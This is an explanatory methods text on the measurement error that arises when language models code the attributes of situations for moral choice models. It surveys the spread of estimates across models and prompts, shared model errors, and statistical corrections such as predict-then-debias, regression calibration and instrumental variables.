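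Ludwig and colleagues also give two examples with real data in which the coded labels are used as regressors. In one, five models, each run with nine prompts, labelled financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company. The researchers then regressed the company's later stock returns on the labels. Across the 45 combinations of model and prompt, the middle 90% of estimates for a "good news" label ran from −2.48 to 0.08 for one-day returns and from −1.58 to 1.19 for ten-day returns. For comparison, the average ten-day return was 0.59.

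That spread probably exaggerates the problem. The regression also included each model's rating of how big the news was and the interaction of that rating with the label. The estimate for the label alone therefore applies to good news of zero magnitude, which few headlines contain, and it will vary with how each model uses the magnitude scale.

The results varied less in the other example. Four models labelled the policy topics of 10,000 bills in the US Congress, and the researchers used these labels to explain who had sponsored each bill. The estimated share of health bills with a Democratic sponsor ranged from 61.7% to 65.5% across the middle 90% of setups. But Democrats sponsored 60.4% of all bills, so the estimated gap between health bills and all bills varied severalfold, from about 1 to 5 percentage points, even though the labels were fairly good.

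### Has the spread narrowed with newer models?

The bills allow one comparison across model generations, because trained people had already coded their topics. Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills, ran the regressions with the topics the models assigned as regressors, and counted how often a 95% confidence interval contained the estimate from the human codes, which should happen 95% of the time.

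| Coder model | Median regression | Regression at the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90.1% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.0% | 40.5% |

With every model, the typical regression was nearly fine but the worst ones were bad. The GPT-5 versions did no better than GPT-4o, but they are the small, cheap versions, so the table is weak evidence about the strongest models of that generation.

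Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, had eight open-weight models recode the outcomes of two published studies. In the first, a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, human scores of the pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) did not give the effect closest to 0.44. The second study found that Russian state television credited officials with good economic news more than it blamed them for bad news. Recoding with two of the eight models reversed that finding.

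Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model here. In a simulation by Yang and Wang, labels from two coders with accuracies of 93.6% and 93.8% led to estimates of 0.37 and 1.43 for an effect whose true size was 1, because the coders made their mistakes in different groups.

Models from late 2026 still differ as coders. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested whether models rely on memory when a text lacks the evidence for a code. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so under some conditions, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not in any of ten comparisons. Safeguards added in the last stage of the experiment removed the effect. A model that recognises a well-publicised crash could similarly code it using memorised facts about the outcome.

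Some results are stable despite such differences. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), three models sorting texts by topic produced largely the same five most common topics, although two of them agreed on only 75% of the labels. Totals are easier to estimate accurately than a choice model's weights, though, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 exercise with the strongest models of late 2026, so there is no good evidence that the spread has disappeared. Current models probably agree more than older ones about clear facts, such as whether a car crossed a line. It would be unwise to assume the same for responsibility or distress.

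### The study that is missing

No published study appears to have measured how the weights in a moral choice model change with the language model and prompt used to code the situations. In the nearest work on choice models, *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025) used language models to propose which terms a multinomial logit should include, not to code the attributes.

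The missing study would be fairly cheap. A team would collect one set of choices, say 50 people's answers for each of 1,000 scenes. Eight models from different developers would then code every scene with ten prompts each, producing 960,000 values if each scene has two manoeuvres with six attributes each. The team would fit the same logit to each of the 80 codings, using the same choices every time, so any difference between the 80 sets of weights would come from the coding.

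The prompts should vary in wording, in the order of the answers and in how many scenes go into one query. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that sending one text at a time usually gave worse classifications than sending several together. The team should repeat some setups exactly to show how much the weights vary between identical runs. It should also report setups that fail. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which ran a similar exercise in political science, called a multiverse analysis, found complete failures far more common than the literature suggests.

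For each attribute, the team would report the full range of weights, and also the range of ratios between weights, because coding error changes the overall scale. In the cyclist scene, braking adds one step of harm and crossing adds one step of law-breaking, so the vehicle crosses whenever harm has the larger weight. If the ratio of harm to law-breaking ran from 0.8 to 2.5 across setups, the vehicle would brake under some setups and cross under others. The share of setups that favor crossing is not a probability, because the results from ten prompts for one model are not independent. The team also should not keep only the setup that predicts choices best, because value leakage can improve the fit.

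The results would be easier to interpret if several people also coded the same scenes, which would show whether models differ from each other more than people do. The team could also include scenes whose attribute values it already knows. The campus experiment by Gros and colleagues would be an easy place to start. A team could rewrite its 30 tasks as short stories, have each setup recover the attribute levels from them, and compare the resulting weights with those from the assigned levels. Thirty tasks are too few for precise weights, but they would show which setups came closest.

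### Why agreement is weak evidence

All 80 setups could give similar weights and still be wrong. With enough scenes, equally noisy coders shrink a weight by the same proportion, even if their random errors are independent. Comparing the codes rather than the weights would reveal this noise. Using repeated codings as instruments, discussed in a later section, relies on the same idea.

Errors that the models share are harder to find. If every model exaggerated the harm in illegal manoeuvres as much as the coder in the earlier example did, all 80 setups would wrongly suggest that people prefer breaking the law. The literacy trial may be a real case of a shared error. Scores from all eight models gave a smaller effect than the 0.44 from the human scores, so averaging the models would not have recovered it.

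Models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A team that picks the eight most accurate models to code situations may therefore pick models that make many of the same mistakes.

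The researchers also found high correlations between models' errors in rating job applicants, a task closer to scoring harm. But they measured those errors against human ratings, and any mistake in a human rating shows up in every model's measured error, so the true correlation is probably lower.

The results of Baumann and colleagues also point to shared errors. Their seven best models, each run with at least five prompts, produced false differences about 27% of the time. If these 35 or more combinations of model and prompt had erred independently, nearly every hypothesis without a real difference would have had at least one false result. Only 70% did, so the errors were concentrated in the same hypotheses.

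Taking a majority vote across models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4% of them. Disagreement between setups is much more informative than agreement, because if two setups give different weights for the same attribute and the same choices, at least one of the weights is wrong.

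## How can a human-coded subsample correct the weights?

Human codes can reveal the errors that coder models share. A team can have people code a random subsample of the situations and measure how much the weights estimated from machine codes differ from those estimated from human codes. It can then use that difference to adjust the weights estimated from machine codes on all the situations. Statisticians call a large family of these methods prediction-powered inference. Most work on them concerns coded outcomes, so they need some extra care in choice models, where the codes describe attributes.

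### Correcting one weight

Suppose a coder model has coded 10,000 clips and people have coded a random 400 of them. The team fits the same logit three times and gets these weights on harm, leaving out the minus signs:

- 1.05 with human codes on the 400 clips
- 0.72 with machine codes on the same 400 clips
- 0.70 with machine codes on all 10,000 clips

On the 400 clips, machine codes lower the weight by 0.33. Adding 0.33 to 0.70 gives a corrected weight of 1.03. In symbols,

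corrected weight = γ(all) + [θ(sub) − γ(sub)]

where θ is a weight estimated from human codes, γ is one estimated from machine codes, and "sub" is the subsample. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, call this approach "predict-then-debias".

The figure of 1.05 depends on 400 clips that may be unusual. The weight estimated from the machine codes is slightly higher on those clips than on the full set, which suggests that people's choices in those clips make harm look a little more important than it is. The correction therefore lowers 1.05 by 0.02.

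The correction works for random, systematic and differential error, so the team doesn't need to know why the machine codes are wrong. With enough clips, the machine-coded weights from the full sample and the subsample converge to the same wrong value and cancel, which leaves the weight that human codes would give. In an earlier example, people ignored harm, but a coder with access to their choices produced a harm weight of −0.50. If the subsample gave a weight of 0.03 with human codes and −0.52 with machine codes, the corrected weight would be −0.50 + (0.03 − (−0.52)) = 0.05, which is close to zero.

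The last machine-coded fit can use only the clips without human codes, as Kluger and colleagues do, or all the clips, as in the example above, which follows an older version. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, trace the older version to a statistics paper from 2000. The two versions are equally precise in large samples if the team draws a simple random subsample and tunes the correction as described below.

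Kluger and colleagues tested the method on real data for which they had accurate values. In one test, they explained house prices by income, road length and brightness at night, and replaced the last two with estimates from daytime satellite images. The uncorrected weight on brightness was consistently too high. The corrected weight was about right on average and varied less than the weight from the accurately measured subsample alone. They fitted a logit with machine-coded explanatory variables in only one of their seven experiments, which concerned tree cover and also had a machine-coded outcome. The theory covers logits, but nobody appears to have tried the method on a model of moral choice.

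### How much should the correction rely on machine codes?

The correction helps only if the human-coded and machine-coded weights on the subsample tend to be too high or too low together. They usually are to some extent, because they come from the same choices. If the last fit uses only the other 9,600 clips, which would still give about 0.70, the variance is

Var(corrected) = Var[γ(rest)] + Var[θ(sub) − γ(sub)]

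Suppose the standard errors are 0.20 for θ(sub), 0.15 for γ(sub) and 0.03 for γ(rest). If the two subsample weights have a correlation of 0.8, the corrected weight has a standard error of 0.12, compared with 0.20 from the human codes alone. If the correlation is only 0.3, the corrected weight's standard error is 0.21, and the team would do slightly better using only the human codes.

Tuning prevents this. The team multiplies the machine-coded part by a number ω:

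corrected weight = θ(sub) + ω[γ(rest) − γ(sub)]

With ω = 1 this is the full correction, and with ω = 0 it is the human-coded weight. The variance is smallest when

ω = Cov[θ(sub), γ(sub)] / (Var[γ(sub)] + Var[γ(rest)])

This is about 1.03 when the correlation is 0.8 and 0.38 when it is 0.3. With the correlation of 0.3, the corrected weight is 1.04 and its standard error falls to 0.19, slightly below the standard error from human codes alone.

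With several attributes, ω becomes a matrix. In a full matrix, the discrepancy in one weight can help to correct another. For example, the discrepancy between the two machine-coded weights on law-breaking can help to correct the weight on harm. For a model with 14 parameters, like the one Gros and colleagues fitted, a full matrix requires estimating 196 tuning values from a small subsample. A diagonal matrix corrects each weight using only its own discrepancy, so it requires 14. In the experiments by Kluger and colleagues, the diagonal version gave intervals that were nearly as narrow as the full version's and somewhat more reliable. They recommend the diagonal matrix as the default and advise against skipping the tuning.

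The bootstrap is the easiest way to get confidence intervals. A program draws clips at random with replacement, refits all three logits and combines the results, perhaps 2,000 times. The 95% interval for each weight is the middle 95% of its corrected values. For a goal function, the program should also calculate the ratio of the corrected weights in each draw.

Those intervals will often be disappointingly wide. In the example, the corrected weight has a standard error of 0.12, compared with 0.03 for the naive weight, whose narrower interval is centered on the wrong value. A real but small weight could therefore look significant before the correction and not after it. This explains why corrections in the study by Baumann and colleagues prevented false findings but missed many real ones.

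### Other ways to use the same human codes

Design-based supervised learning corrects the coded values before fitting the model. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for regressions in which the coded variable is the outcome. A statistical model first predicts the human code from the machine code and other information. The researcher then calculates

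corrected value = prediction + (R/π)(human code − prediction)

where R is 1 if people coded the item and 0 if they didn't, and π is the item's chance of selection. Suppose π is 0.04 and the model predicts 0.7 for a manoeuvre that people code as illegal (1). Its corrected value is 0.7 + 0.3/0.04 = 8.2. That is absurd for a yes-or-no attribute, but the large corrections make up for all the uncoded items that keep their predictions, so the average is right. The machine codes can have any pattern of error, as long as the researcher knows π and it is above zero for every item.

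These values work as outcomes because the outcome y enters the logit's equations, Σ(y − P)xₖ = 0, linearly, so they only need to be right on average. An attribute also enters P through an exponential, so being right on average isn't enough. For example, 0 and 2 average 1, but exp(0) and exp(2) average 4.2, while exp(1) is 2.7. Egami and colleagues accordingly list text used as a predictor as outside their setting.

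A researcher can avoid this by correcting the equations instead of the values. The corrected equations add the machine-coded version for every clip to a weighted difference between the human-coded and machine-coded versions for the subsample. Ji and colleagues describe a 1994 method of this kind, designed for missing explanatory variables. However, Kluger and colleagues warn that when the explanatory variables are machine-coded, some prediction-powered versions can have no single well-defined best answer for the fitting program to find. Predict-then-debias avoids this because each of its three fits is an ordinary logit.

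Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, treat the human codes that nobody collected as missing data. They mainly assume that the situations people coded are comparable to the ones they didn't, once the analysis accounts for certain recorded features. A team could code more night-time clips than daytime ones if it adjusts for the time of day, but it could not let coders skip clips they found confusing. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, write that the framework covers machine-coded outcomes, explanatory variables or both, and their examples include linear regression and two common designs for estimating causal effects. The same theory should extend to a logit, but a researcher would have to derive or find the right formula.

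Regression calibration is older and assumes more. It replaces each machine code with the best guess of the true value, given the code and the other attributes. The earlier example of noisy harm codes already contains the calculation. There, the best guess of harm was 0.75W₁ + 0.125X₂, where W₁ is the harm code and X₂ is law-breaking, and the naive regression gave 0.75W₁ + 0.625X₂. Since

0.75W₁ + 0.625X₂ = 1 × (0.75W₁ + 0.125X₂) + 0.5X₂

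a regression on the best guess recovers the true weights of 1 and 0.5. The subsample's job is to supply the formula for the guess. This also fixes many systematic errors. If the coder adds 0.8 of a step of harm for every step of law-breaking, the formula subtracts it again.

Regression calibration fails with differential error, because it assumes that the codes carry no further information about the choice once the true attributes are known. It is also only approximate in a logit, because the part of harm that the best guess doesn't capture still shrinks the weights. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) describes the remaining bias as small when the attribute has a modest effect, the error is small or the outcome is rare. Choices between two manoeuvres are usually more balanced than that, so the bias here depends mostly on the sizes of the effect and the error.

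| Method | Main assumption | Systematic error | Differential error | Machine-coded attributes in a logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-debias | Known chance of human coding for every situation | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
| Design-based supervised learning | Known chance of human coding for every situation | Allowed | Allowed | Not in its basic form, which is for outcomes |
| Carlson–Dell framework | Coded and uncoded situations comparable after adjusting for recorded features | Allowed | Allowed | Possible in principle, but needs its own formula |
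| Regression calibration | Codes unrelated to choices once true attributes are known | Allowed if the calibration formula captures it | Not allowed | Approximately |

For a moral choice model, predict-then-debias seems the best default. Regression calibration is a useful second estimate, and a large gap between the two estimates would be a reason to check for differential error.

### Keeping the coder's probabilities

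A single label from a coder model doesn't show how close the decision was. The model can instead give a probability for each level, such as 60% for "no injury" and 40% for "minor injury". The prompt has to make clear that these are the probabilities that each code is correct, not the chance that someone gets hurt.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested whether this extra information improves a regression. Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B) assigned category probabilities to news sentences, online comments and protest reports. Wang and Li then ran each regression twice, once with the probabilities and once with only the most likely category. Without human codes, the probabilities gave smaller errors in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but after correction with human codes they did so in all nine.

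Keeping probabilities cut the typical error in the coefficients by 3.4% to 20.8% when the model's output went directly into the correction. The cut was only 0.6% to 4.1% when a statistical model first learned to predict the human codes from that output, as in design-based supervised learning. But this learned correction was already more accurate without probabilities, and it gave smaller errors than human codes alone in every case. On the online comments, direct correction gave larger errors than human codes alone for two of the three models, even with probabilities. Predict-then-debias carries the same risk unless it is tuned.

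Correction can also increase the error when the subsample is small. With 450 human codes for the protest reports, every uncorrected regression had a smaller typical error than every corrected one (3.4 to 4.1 percentage points, against 4.1 to 5.4). The machine codes were accurate enough that the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. More human codes would reduce that noise, but having the model code more clips would not reduce the bias in an uncorrected estimate. A team needs some human codes to tell whether correction would reduce its error.

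In all these tests the coded variable was the outcome of a linear regression, so the gain from using probabilities for attributes in a choice model is untested. Predict-then-debias would let the team replace the 0-or-1 variable for "minor injury" with its probability in both machine-coded fits, since those fits can use any stand-in for the human codes. Storing the probabilities takes almost no effort, so it seems worth doing anyway.

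### Which situations should people code?

The team should draw whole situations at random, not individual choices. Suppose 50 people judge each of 1,000 scenes. If the team draws a tenth of the scenes, people have to code only 100 scenes to provide human codes for 5,000 choices. If it draws a tenth of the choices instead, it also gets 5,000 choices, but people have to code about 995 scenes.

People need to code both manoeuvres in each sampled scene on every attribute that the model coded, or the scene can't be used in the human-coded fit.

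All the choices in a scene share the same codes, so the bootstrap should draw whole scenes with all their choices. Kluger and colleagues give a version for grouped data like this, but it assumes that the groups don't overlap. When each participant judges many scenes, choices also cluster by person, and drawing scenes alone doesn't account for that. A study with a few participants who each judge hundreds of scenes would therefore need a more elaborate method.

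Rare attributes need extra clips, as they do in validation. If crossing is illegal in 5% of clips, a simple random sample of 400 would contain about 20 illegal crossings. If people rejected all of them, the human-coded logit couldn't produce a finite weight on legality. A coder that classifies 95% of both legal and illegal crossings correctly would flag 950 of the 10,000 clips, half of them correctly. The team could instead draw 200 clips from the flagged group and 200 from the other 9,050, which would yield about 100 illegal crossings.

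Each clip then needs a weight of one over its chance of selection, which is about 4.8 for the flagged clips and 45 for the unflagged ones. If people find an illegal crossing that the coder missed, that clip counts as 45 and can change the result a lot. Replacing some flagged clips with unflagged ones makes the estimate steadier but leaves fewer illegal crossings in the subsample.

Dell and Rambachan suggest coding more of the items that are hard for the model by hand. Disagreement among several models is one sign of difficulty. Every clip still needs some chance of selection, because a team that checked only the clips where models disagree would miss the errors that all the models share.

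### How many are enough?

Dell and Rambachan think a couple of hundred good human codes are often enough when the variable is yes-or-no and the model is reasonably accurate. That is probably too few for a logit with six attributes, each with several levels, and some rare cases.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a planning rule of thumb that machine codes reduce the number of human codes needed by roughly R², the squared correlation between the machine and human codes. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number by 81%, and 0.7 by about half. The rule applies to averages of a coded outcome. By the paper's formula for yes-or-no codes, a machine coder that gets 95% of both classes right reduces the number by 81% when half the cases are positive, but by only 45% when 5% are. For comparisons within pairs, as for the options in a choice model, the relevant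 correlation is between the machine-coded and human-coded differences.

For a weight, what matters is the correlation between the human-coded and machine-coded estimates, which the team can get from a pilot. Suppose a pilot with 100 human-coded clips gives a standard error of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.8, and the team wants a standard error of 0.10. Human codes alone would require 1,600 clips, because quartering a standard error takes 16 times as many. With the best ω, the variance of the human-coded weight falls by the factor

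1 − (1 − share of clips that people code) × correlation²

and about 640 clips are enough. With three coders, two manoeuvres, six attributes and half a minute per judgement, that takes 192 hours instead of 480. A pilot this small gives only a rough correlation, so the team should allow a margin. It also needs to do the calculation for every weight that matters, because the 640 clips that suffice for harm may be too few for legality.

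Keeping these clips out of prompt development matters here too, because if the team tunes the prompt on them, the machine codes will be more accurate for them than for other clips and the correction will be too small.

### When the human codes are wrong

All these methods treat the human codes as correct. A perfect correction gives the weights that the same choice model would produce if people coded every situation, so any errors people make in coding would still affect the weights.

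Random errors in the human codes therefore still shrink the corrected weight. If each coder's harm scores have a reliability of 0.64, as in an earlier example, a correction based on one coder's scores would leave the weight 36% too low in a linear regression on harm alone. The average of three coders' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.64 / (1 + 2 × 0.64) = 0.84, which reduces the shortfall to 16%.

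Averaging doesn't remove errors that coders share. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 items with two human coders who tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items. The true slope was 1, but the estimates from uncorrected machine codes and from corrections based on the coders' majority vote were all 0.41 to 0.85 too low, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

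Their solution is to have an expert decide the correct codes for a random subset of the human-coded items. The expert's codes correct the ordinary human codes, which then correct the machine codes. In the simulations, this removed the bias, and the intervals contained the true slope about 95% of the time. When the ordinary codes were informative, it also reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's codes alone. The expert can concentrate on items where the coders disagree, but must also see some where they agree, since coders can agree on a wrong code.

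This method is for yes-or-no outcomes and doesn't apply directly to attributes in a logit. A team could instead treat only the clips that the expert settled as its human-coded subsample and use predict-then-debias. This discards the other human codes, so the intervals will be wider. If the expert is biased, the bias remains, as Chew and Williams also found. For responsibility, where there may be no expert, the result still depends on which coders are chosen, and arguable scenes still need the range of weights described earlier.

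Human coders can also follow the codebook perfectly and still record the wrong thing, as in the scene where viewers were sure that the taxi would hit the car. If the coders and the model both score that harm as 0, their codes don't differ, so the correction can't fix the error. To explain people's choices, the team can use viewers' own estimates of the harm in the sampled scenes as the human codes. The correction then moves the weights towards those that viewers' beliefs would give.

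## What can be corrected without human-coded data?

A team with no human codes can still correct some coding error by having models code every situation more than once. Disagreement between codings of the same manoeuvre shows roughly how large their errors are, except for any mistakes the codings share. Each method below therefore relies on an assumption about the errors instead of human codes, and most assume that errors in different codings are independent.

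### One coding as an instrument for another

Suppose a model codes the harm of each manoeuvre twice, giving A = X + u and B = X + v. X is the true harm, and the errors u and v average zero and are unrelated to X, to each other and to what people think of the manoeuvre. People's ratings are Y = βX + e. Regressing Y on A gives the usual attenuated weight. The alternative is to use B as an instrument for A, which means calculating

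weight = Cov(B, Y) / Cov(B, A)

The numerator is Cov(X + v, βX + e) = β × Var(X), because v and e are unrelated to everything else. The denominator is Cov(X + v, X + u) = Var(X), because u and v are unrelated to each other. The ratio is therefore β, unaffected by either u or v.

In the earlier example with two correlated attributes, noisy harm codes gave weights of 0.75 on harm and 0.625 on law-breaking, when the true weights were 1 and 0.5. Using a second coding of harm (B) as an instrument for the first (A), with law-breaking still in the regression, recovers the true weights. B's scale doesn't matter, because if B records only half of every difference in harm, the numerator and denominator of the ratio both halve and the estimate stays the same. A must have the right scale, because the harm weight is expressed in A's units.

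Jerzak and Jessee showed that if the codes are standardised first, the instrument corrects too much, because the rescaling already offsets part of the attenuation. With a reliability of 0.8, the instrument gives 1.12 times the true weight. In a regression with one attribute, this can be fixed by dividing the naive weight by the square root of the correlation between the two codings. Jerzak and Jessee used survey answers to a four-question test of political knowledge to predict how strongly people see voting as a duty. The naive weight was 0.42, the instrument gave 1.14, and the square-root correction gave 0.62. A joint statistical model of the answers and the outcome gave 0.67.

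### Borrowing the code of a similar text

Canen and Enamorado, in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, get an instrument without coding anything twice. They split the documents at random into two groups, match each document in the first to the most similar one in the second, and use the matched document's code as the instrument. For the cyclist scene, the instrument would be the harm code of another clip in which a cyclist swerves in front of a car. A poor match makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the coding errors in the two documents are independent.

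The simulations used a true slope of −2. With 20,000 documents and a medium amount of noise, the typical error of the estimate fell from 0.68 with ordinary regression to 0.17 with the instrument. With 5,000 documents and little noise, it rose from 0.18 to 0.25, because the bias was already small and the variance added by the instrument outweighed the reduction in bias. The most informative test gave all documents a common disturbance, as if the coder made the same mistake everywhere. The instrument then barely helped, reducing the typical error from 1.01 to 0.92.

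Canen and Enamorado also reanalysed two published studies. Ash, Krümmel and Slapin had used about 544,000 speeches from Germany's state parliaments to show that speeches on topics more typical of women get fewer reactions, especially when a man gives them. Canen and Enamorado write in their introduction that most effects grew by 50% to 100% after correction, but their detailed results are more mixed. In most cases, the correction increased the effect of a speech's topics by 15% to 60%, and the difference in that effect between male and female speakers by 44% to 111%. Some results also depend on how the researchers matched speeches. For the outcome that counts any reaction, the correction increased the effect of the topics by 2% when they matched speeches on 200 dimensions of vocabulary, and by 73% when they used 50.

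The other study, by Lin, measured Chinese firms' political risk as the share of investors' questions that concerned politics, and found that riskier firms spent more on poverty relief after a government campaign began in 2015. Using the instrument raised the estimate about 30%, from 0.016 to 0.021. But it used only half the data, and the standard error more than doubled to 0.007, so the increase could easily be chance. Canen and Enamorado also had to match firms on topic shares that came from the same coding. They may therefore have matched a firm whose score was too high by accident with another high-scoring firm, which would make the correction too small.

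Canen and Enamorado's key assumption is that the model is right on average for each input. If the same clip went through the model many times, the average code must equal the true harm. They acknowledge this and describe the target as the weight on the model's own average measure. This is a serious limitation for a goal function, because the corrected weight applies to the model's average code for harm, which may differ from the true harm.

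### What happens to a shared bias

An earlier example had a coder that adds 0.8 of a step of harm for every step of law-breaking. Value leakage could produce this pattern in every run and in every model that disapproves of the same things. Suppose each coding also has random error with a variance of 0.25, and that true harm and law-breaking are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. A linear regression of people's ratings on the codes then gives these weights:

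| Codes used | Weight on harm | Weight on law-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| True values | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| One coding | −0.80 | +0.14 |
| Average of ten codings with independent random errors | −0.98 | +0.28 |
| One coding as an instrument for another | −1.00 | +0.30 |

Repeated coding corrects the weight on harm but moves the weight on law-breaking further from the truth, because random noise had been masking part of the bias. A researcher who saw only the improved precision would be more confident that people like breaking the law.

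Even the random part is hard to remove by rerunning one model. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. If two judgments of the same item have a correlation of ρ once the true answer is known, N judgments carry as much information as

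N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ran from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. At a correlation of 0.7, ten are worth 1.37 and a thousand are worth 1.43.

The same correlation limits how much bias the instrument removes. If the errors in A and B have a variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.7, Cov(B, A) is 1.175 instead of 1, and the estimated weight is 0.85 of the true one. The naive weight was 0.80, so the second run removed only a quarter of the bias. Models from different developers, with differently worded prompts, should remove more, though they also make many of the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues used the trees of a random forest (a prediction method that combines many simple models) as instruments for one another. They relied on human-labelled data to discard trees whose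 errors were related, a check that nobody can run directly without labels.

### Why an ordinary instrument fails in a logit

In a linear model, an error of u in the harm code changes the prediction by βu, which averages to zero when multiplied by an instrument unrelated to the error. In a logit, the changes in the predicted probabilities don't average out this way, because attributes enter the probabilities through an exponential. Suppose the true difference in harm between two manoeuvres is 1 and the weight on harm is −2, so 88% of people choose the safer one. If the coded difference is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the correct weight predicts 50% and 98%, for an average of 74%, which is 14 points too low. The gap also changes with the true harm, and therefore with any instrument related to harm. As a result, the usual instrumental-variable equations for a nonlinear model don't hold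 at the true weights, and solving them gives the wrong weights.

A common shortcut is to predict A from B and the other attributes, then use the prediction in place of A in the logit. This is regression calibration with a second coding instead of human codes, so the logit weights are still somewhat too small, but their ratios can be right. In the two-attribute example with normally distributed attributes and errors, a probit gives weights of 0.92 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0.5, so the ratio is still 2. A logit would come close to that ratio. The approximation could be much worse with a harm scale from 0 to 3 and a large weight on harm.

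### Correcting the logit's own equations

Evdokimov and Zeleneev correct the equations that define the weights. Write g(X) for one of these equations, such as (y − P)x in a logit. Replacing X with a code that contains classical error changes the average of g by approximately

(σ² / 2) × average of g″

where σ² is the variance of the error and g″ measures how sharply g curves. Their method subtracts this amount. The researcher doesn't know σ², so the method estimates it together with the weights, using extra equations from a second coding or another instrument. All the equations should hold at once if the weights and σ² are right. For larger errors, the correction itself contains error, and a longer version with derivatives up to the fourth corrects for that too.

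The method worked well in the multinomial logit simulations from the earlier section. In the hardest case, the short correction reduced the shortfall in the effect from 60% to 31%, and the long one brought the effect within about 3% of the truth. With the long correction, tests on the two irrelevant variables went back to about 5% false positives, but the standard deviation of the estimated effect nearly quadrupled. When errors are small, the correction may not be worth this loss of precision. In the simulations based on Canadian travellers, when the error was a quarter as large as the true variation in income, the long correction had a larger typical error than the uncorrected logit (0.19 against 0.14).

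The second coding can have the wrong scale here too, but its errors must be unrelated to those in the main coding. The method also assumes that the error is classical and no larger than the true variation. Evdokimov and Zeleneev argue that a correction designed for classical error is usually better than none, even when the error isn't quite classical. That seems reasonable for small departures, but in the table above, removing the noise made the weight on law-breaking worse.

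### Three codings of a yes-or-no attribute

Errors in yes-or-no codes can't be classical, so these attributes need another method. Suppose three models each code whether a manoeuvre is illegal, and their mistakes are independent once the truth is known. The seven unknowns are the share of manoeuvres that are illegal and two error rates for each model. The models' answers form eight possible patterns whose shares add up to 1, so the data provide seven separate numbers, which is just enough. With two models, there would be five unknowns and only three numbers.

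Egami and Shin build on this idea in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. Their method covers logistic regression and most other models fit by maximum likelihood, whether the miscoded variable is the outcome or an explanatory variable. They also relax the independence assumption by allowing mistakes to have a common cause, such as a long or confusing text, if the researcher can measure that cause and include it. In a traffic study, this would cover three models that all code night-time clips badly, but not three that all treat a solid line as more serious than the law does. With a fourth coding, a statistical test can detect some violations.

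In Zhang and Martinez's results, a model that assumed independent runs, applied to ten runs per item, underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. Adding one parameter for the correlation between runs helped a lot on the balanced half of the benchmark, where 90% of the nominal 95% intervals then contained the correct false-positive rate. But that model still has to assume that the coder answers yes more often when the true answer is yes than when it is no, because without any labels, a systematically wrong coder can't be distinguished from a correct one for which the true answers are swapped.

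### When the size of the error is known

Sometimes a researcher knows how large the errors are from another source. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, derive a correction for linear regression that uses such knowledge. For a yes-or-no attribute that is present in a share p of cases, with few mistakes and equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, the naive weight is roughly

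β × [1 − F / (p(1 − p))]

where F is the number of false positives as a share of all cases. The team still needs F from a human-labelled sample, but a small one is enough, and an earlier validation of the same coder on similar scenes might do.

They applied the correction to 1.27 million job advertisements that a language model had classified as remote or not, with false positives in 1% of test cases. They estimated the link between remote work and pay separately for each occupation, and the correction raised its average size from 0.226 to 0.337. Such a large change from so few mistakes is probably due to occupations where remote jobs are rare. Under the formula, an F of 1% shrinks the weight by 5% if 28% of advertisements are remote, and by 34% if 3% are.

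Researchers don't need human labels to correct error that comes only from counting a limited number of items. Suppose an attribute is the share of viewers' comments on a scene that mention fear, and this share averages 0.3 across scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Sampling noise alone reduces the attribute's reliability to 0.71 with 20 comments per scene and to 0.92 with 100. The researcher can calculate both figures from the number of comments, but they don't account for comments that the model misreads.

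Battaglia and colleagues also estimate the measure and the regression together, by maximum likelihood. They tested this on the diaries of 916 chief executives, using an index of how the executives spent their time to explain their firms' sales. With the full diaries, the usual two-step method and the joint method both gave an effect of about 0.40. With a random tenth of each diary, the two-step estimate fell to 0.21 and the joint estimate was 0.44. The test is convincing because the full-diary estimates are close to the right answer. But the joint method needs a complete statistical model of how the raw data arise, and nobody has one for a commercial vision-language model coding a dashcam clip.

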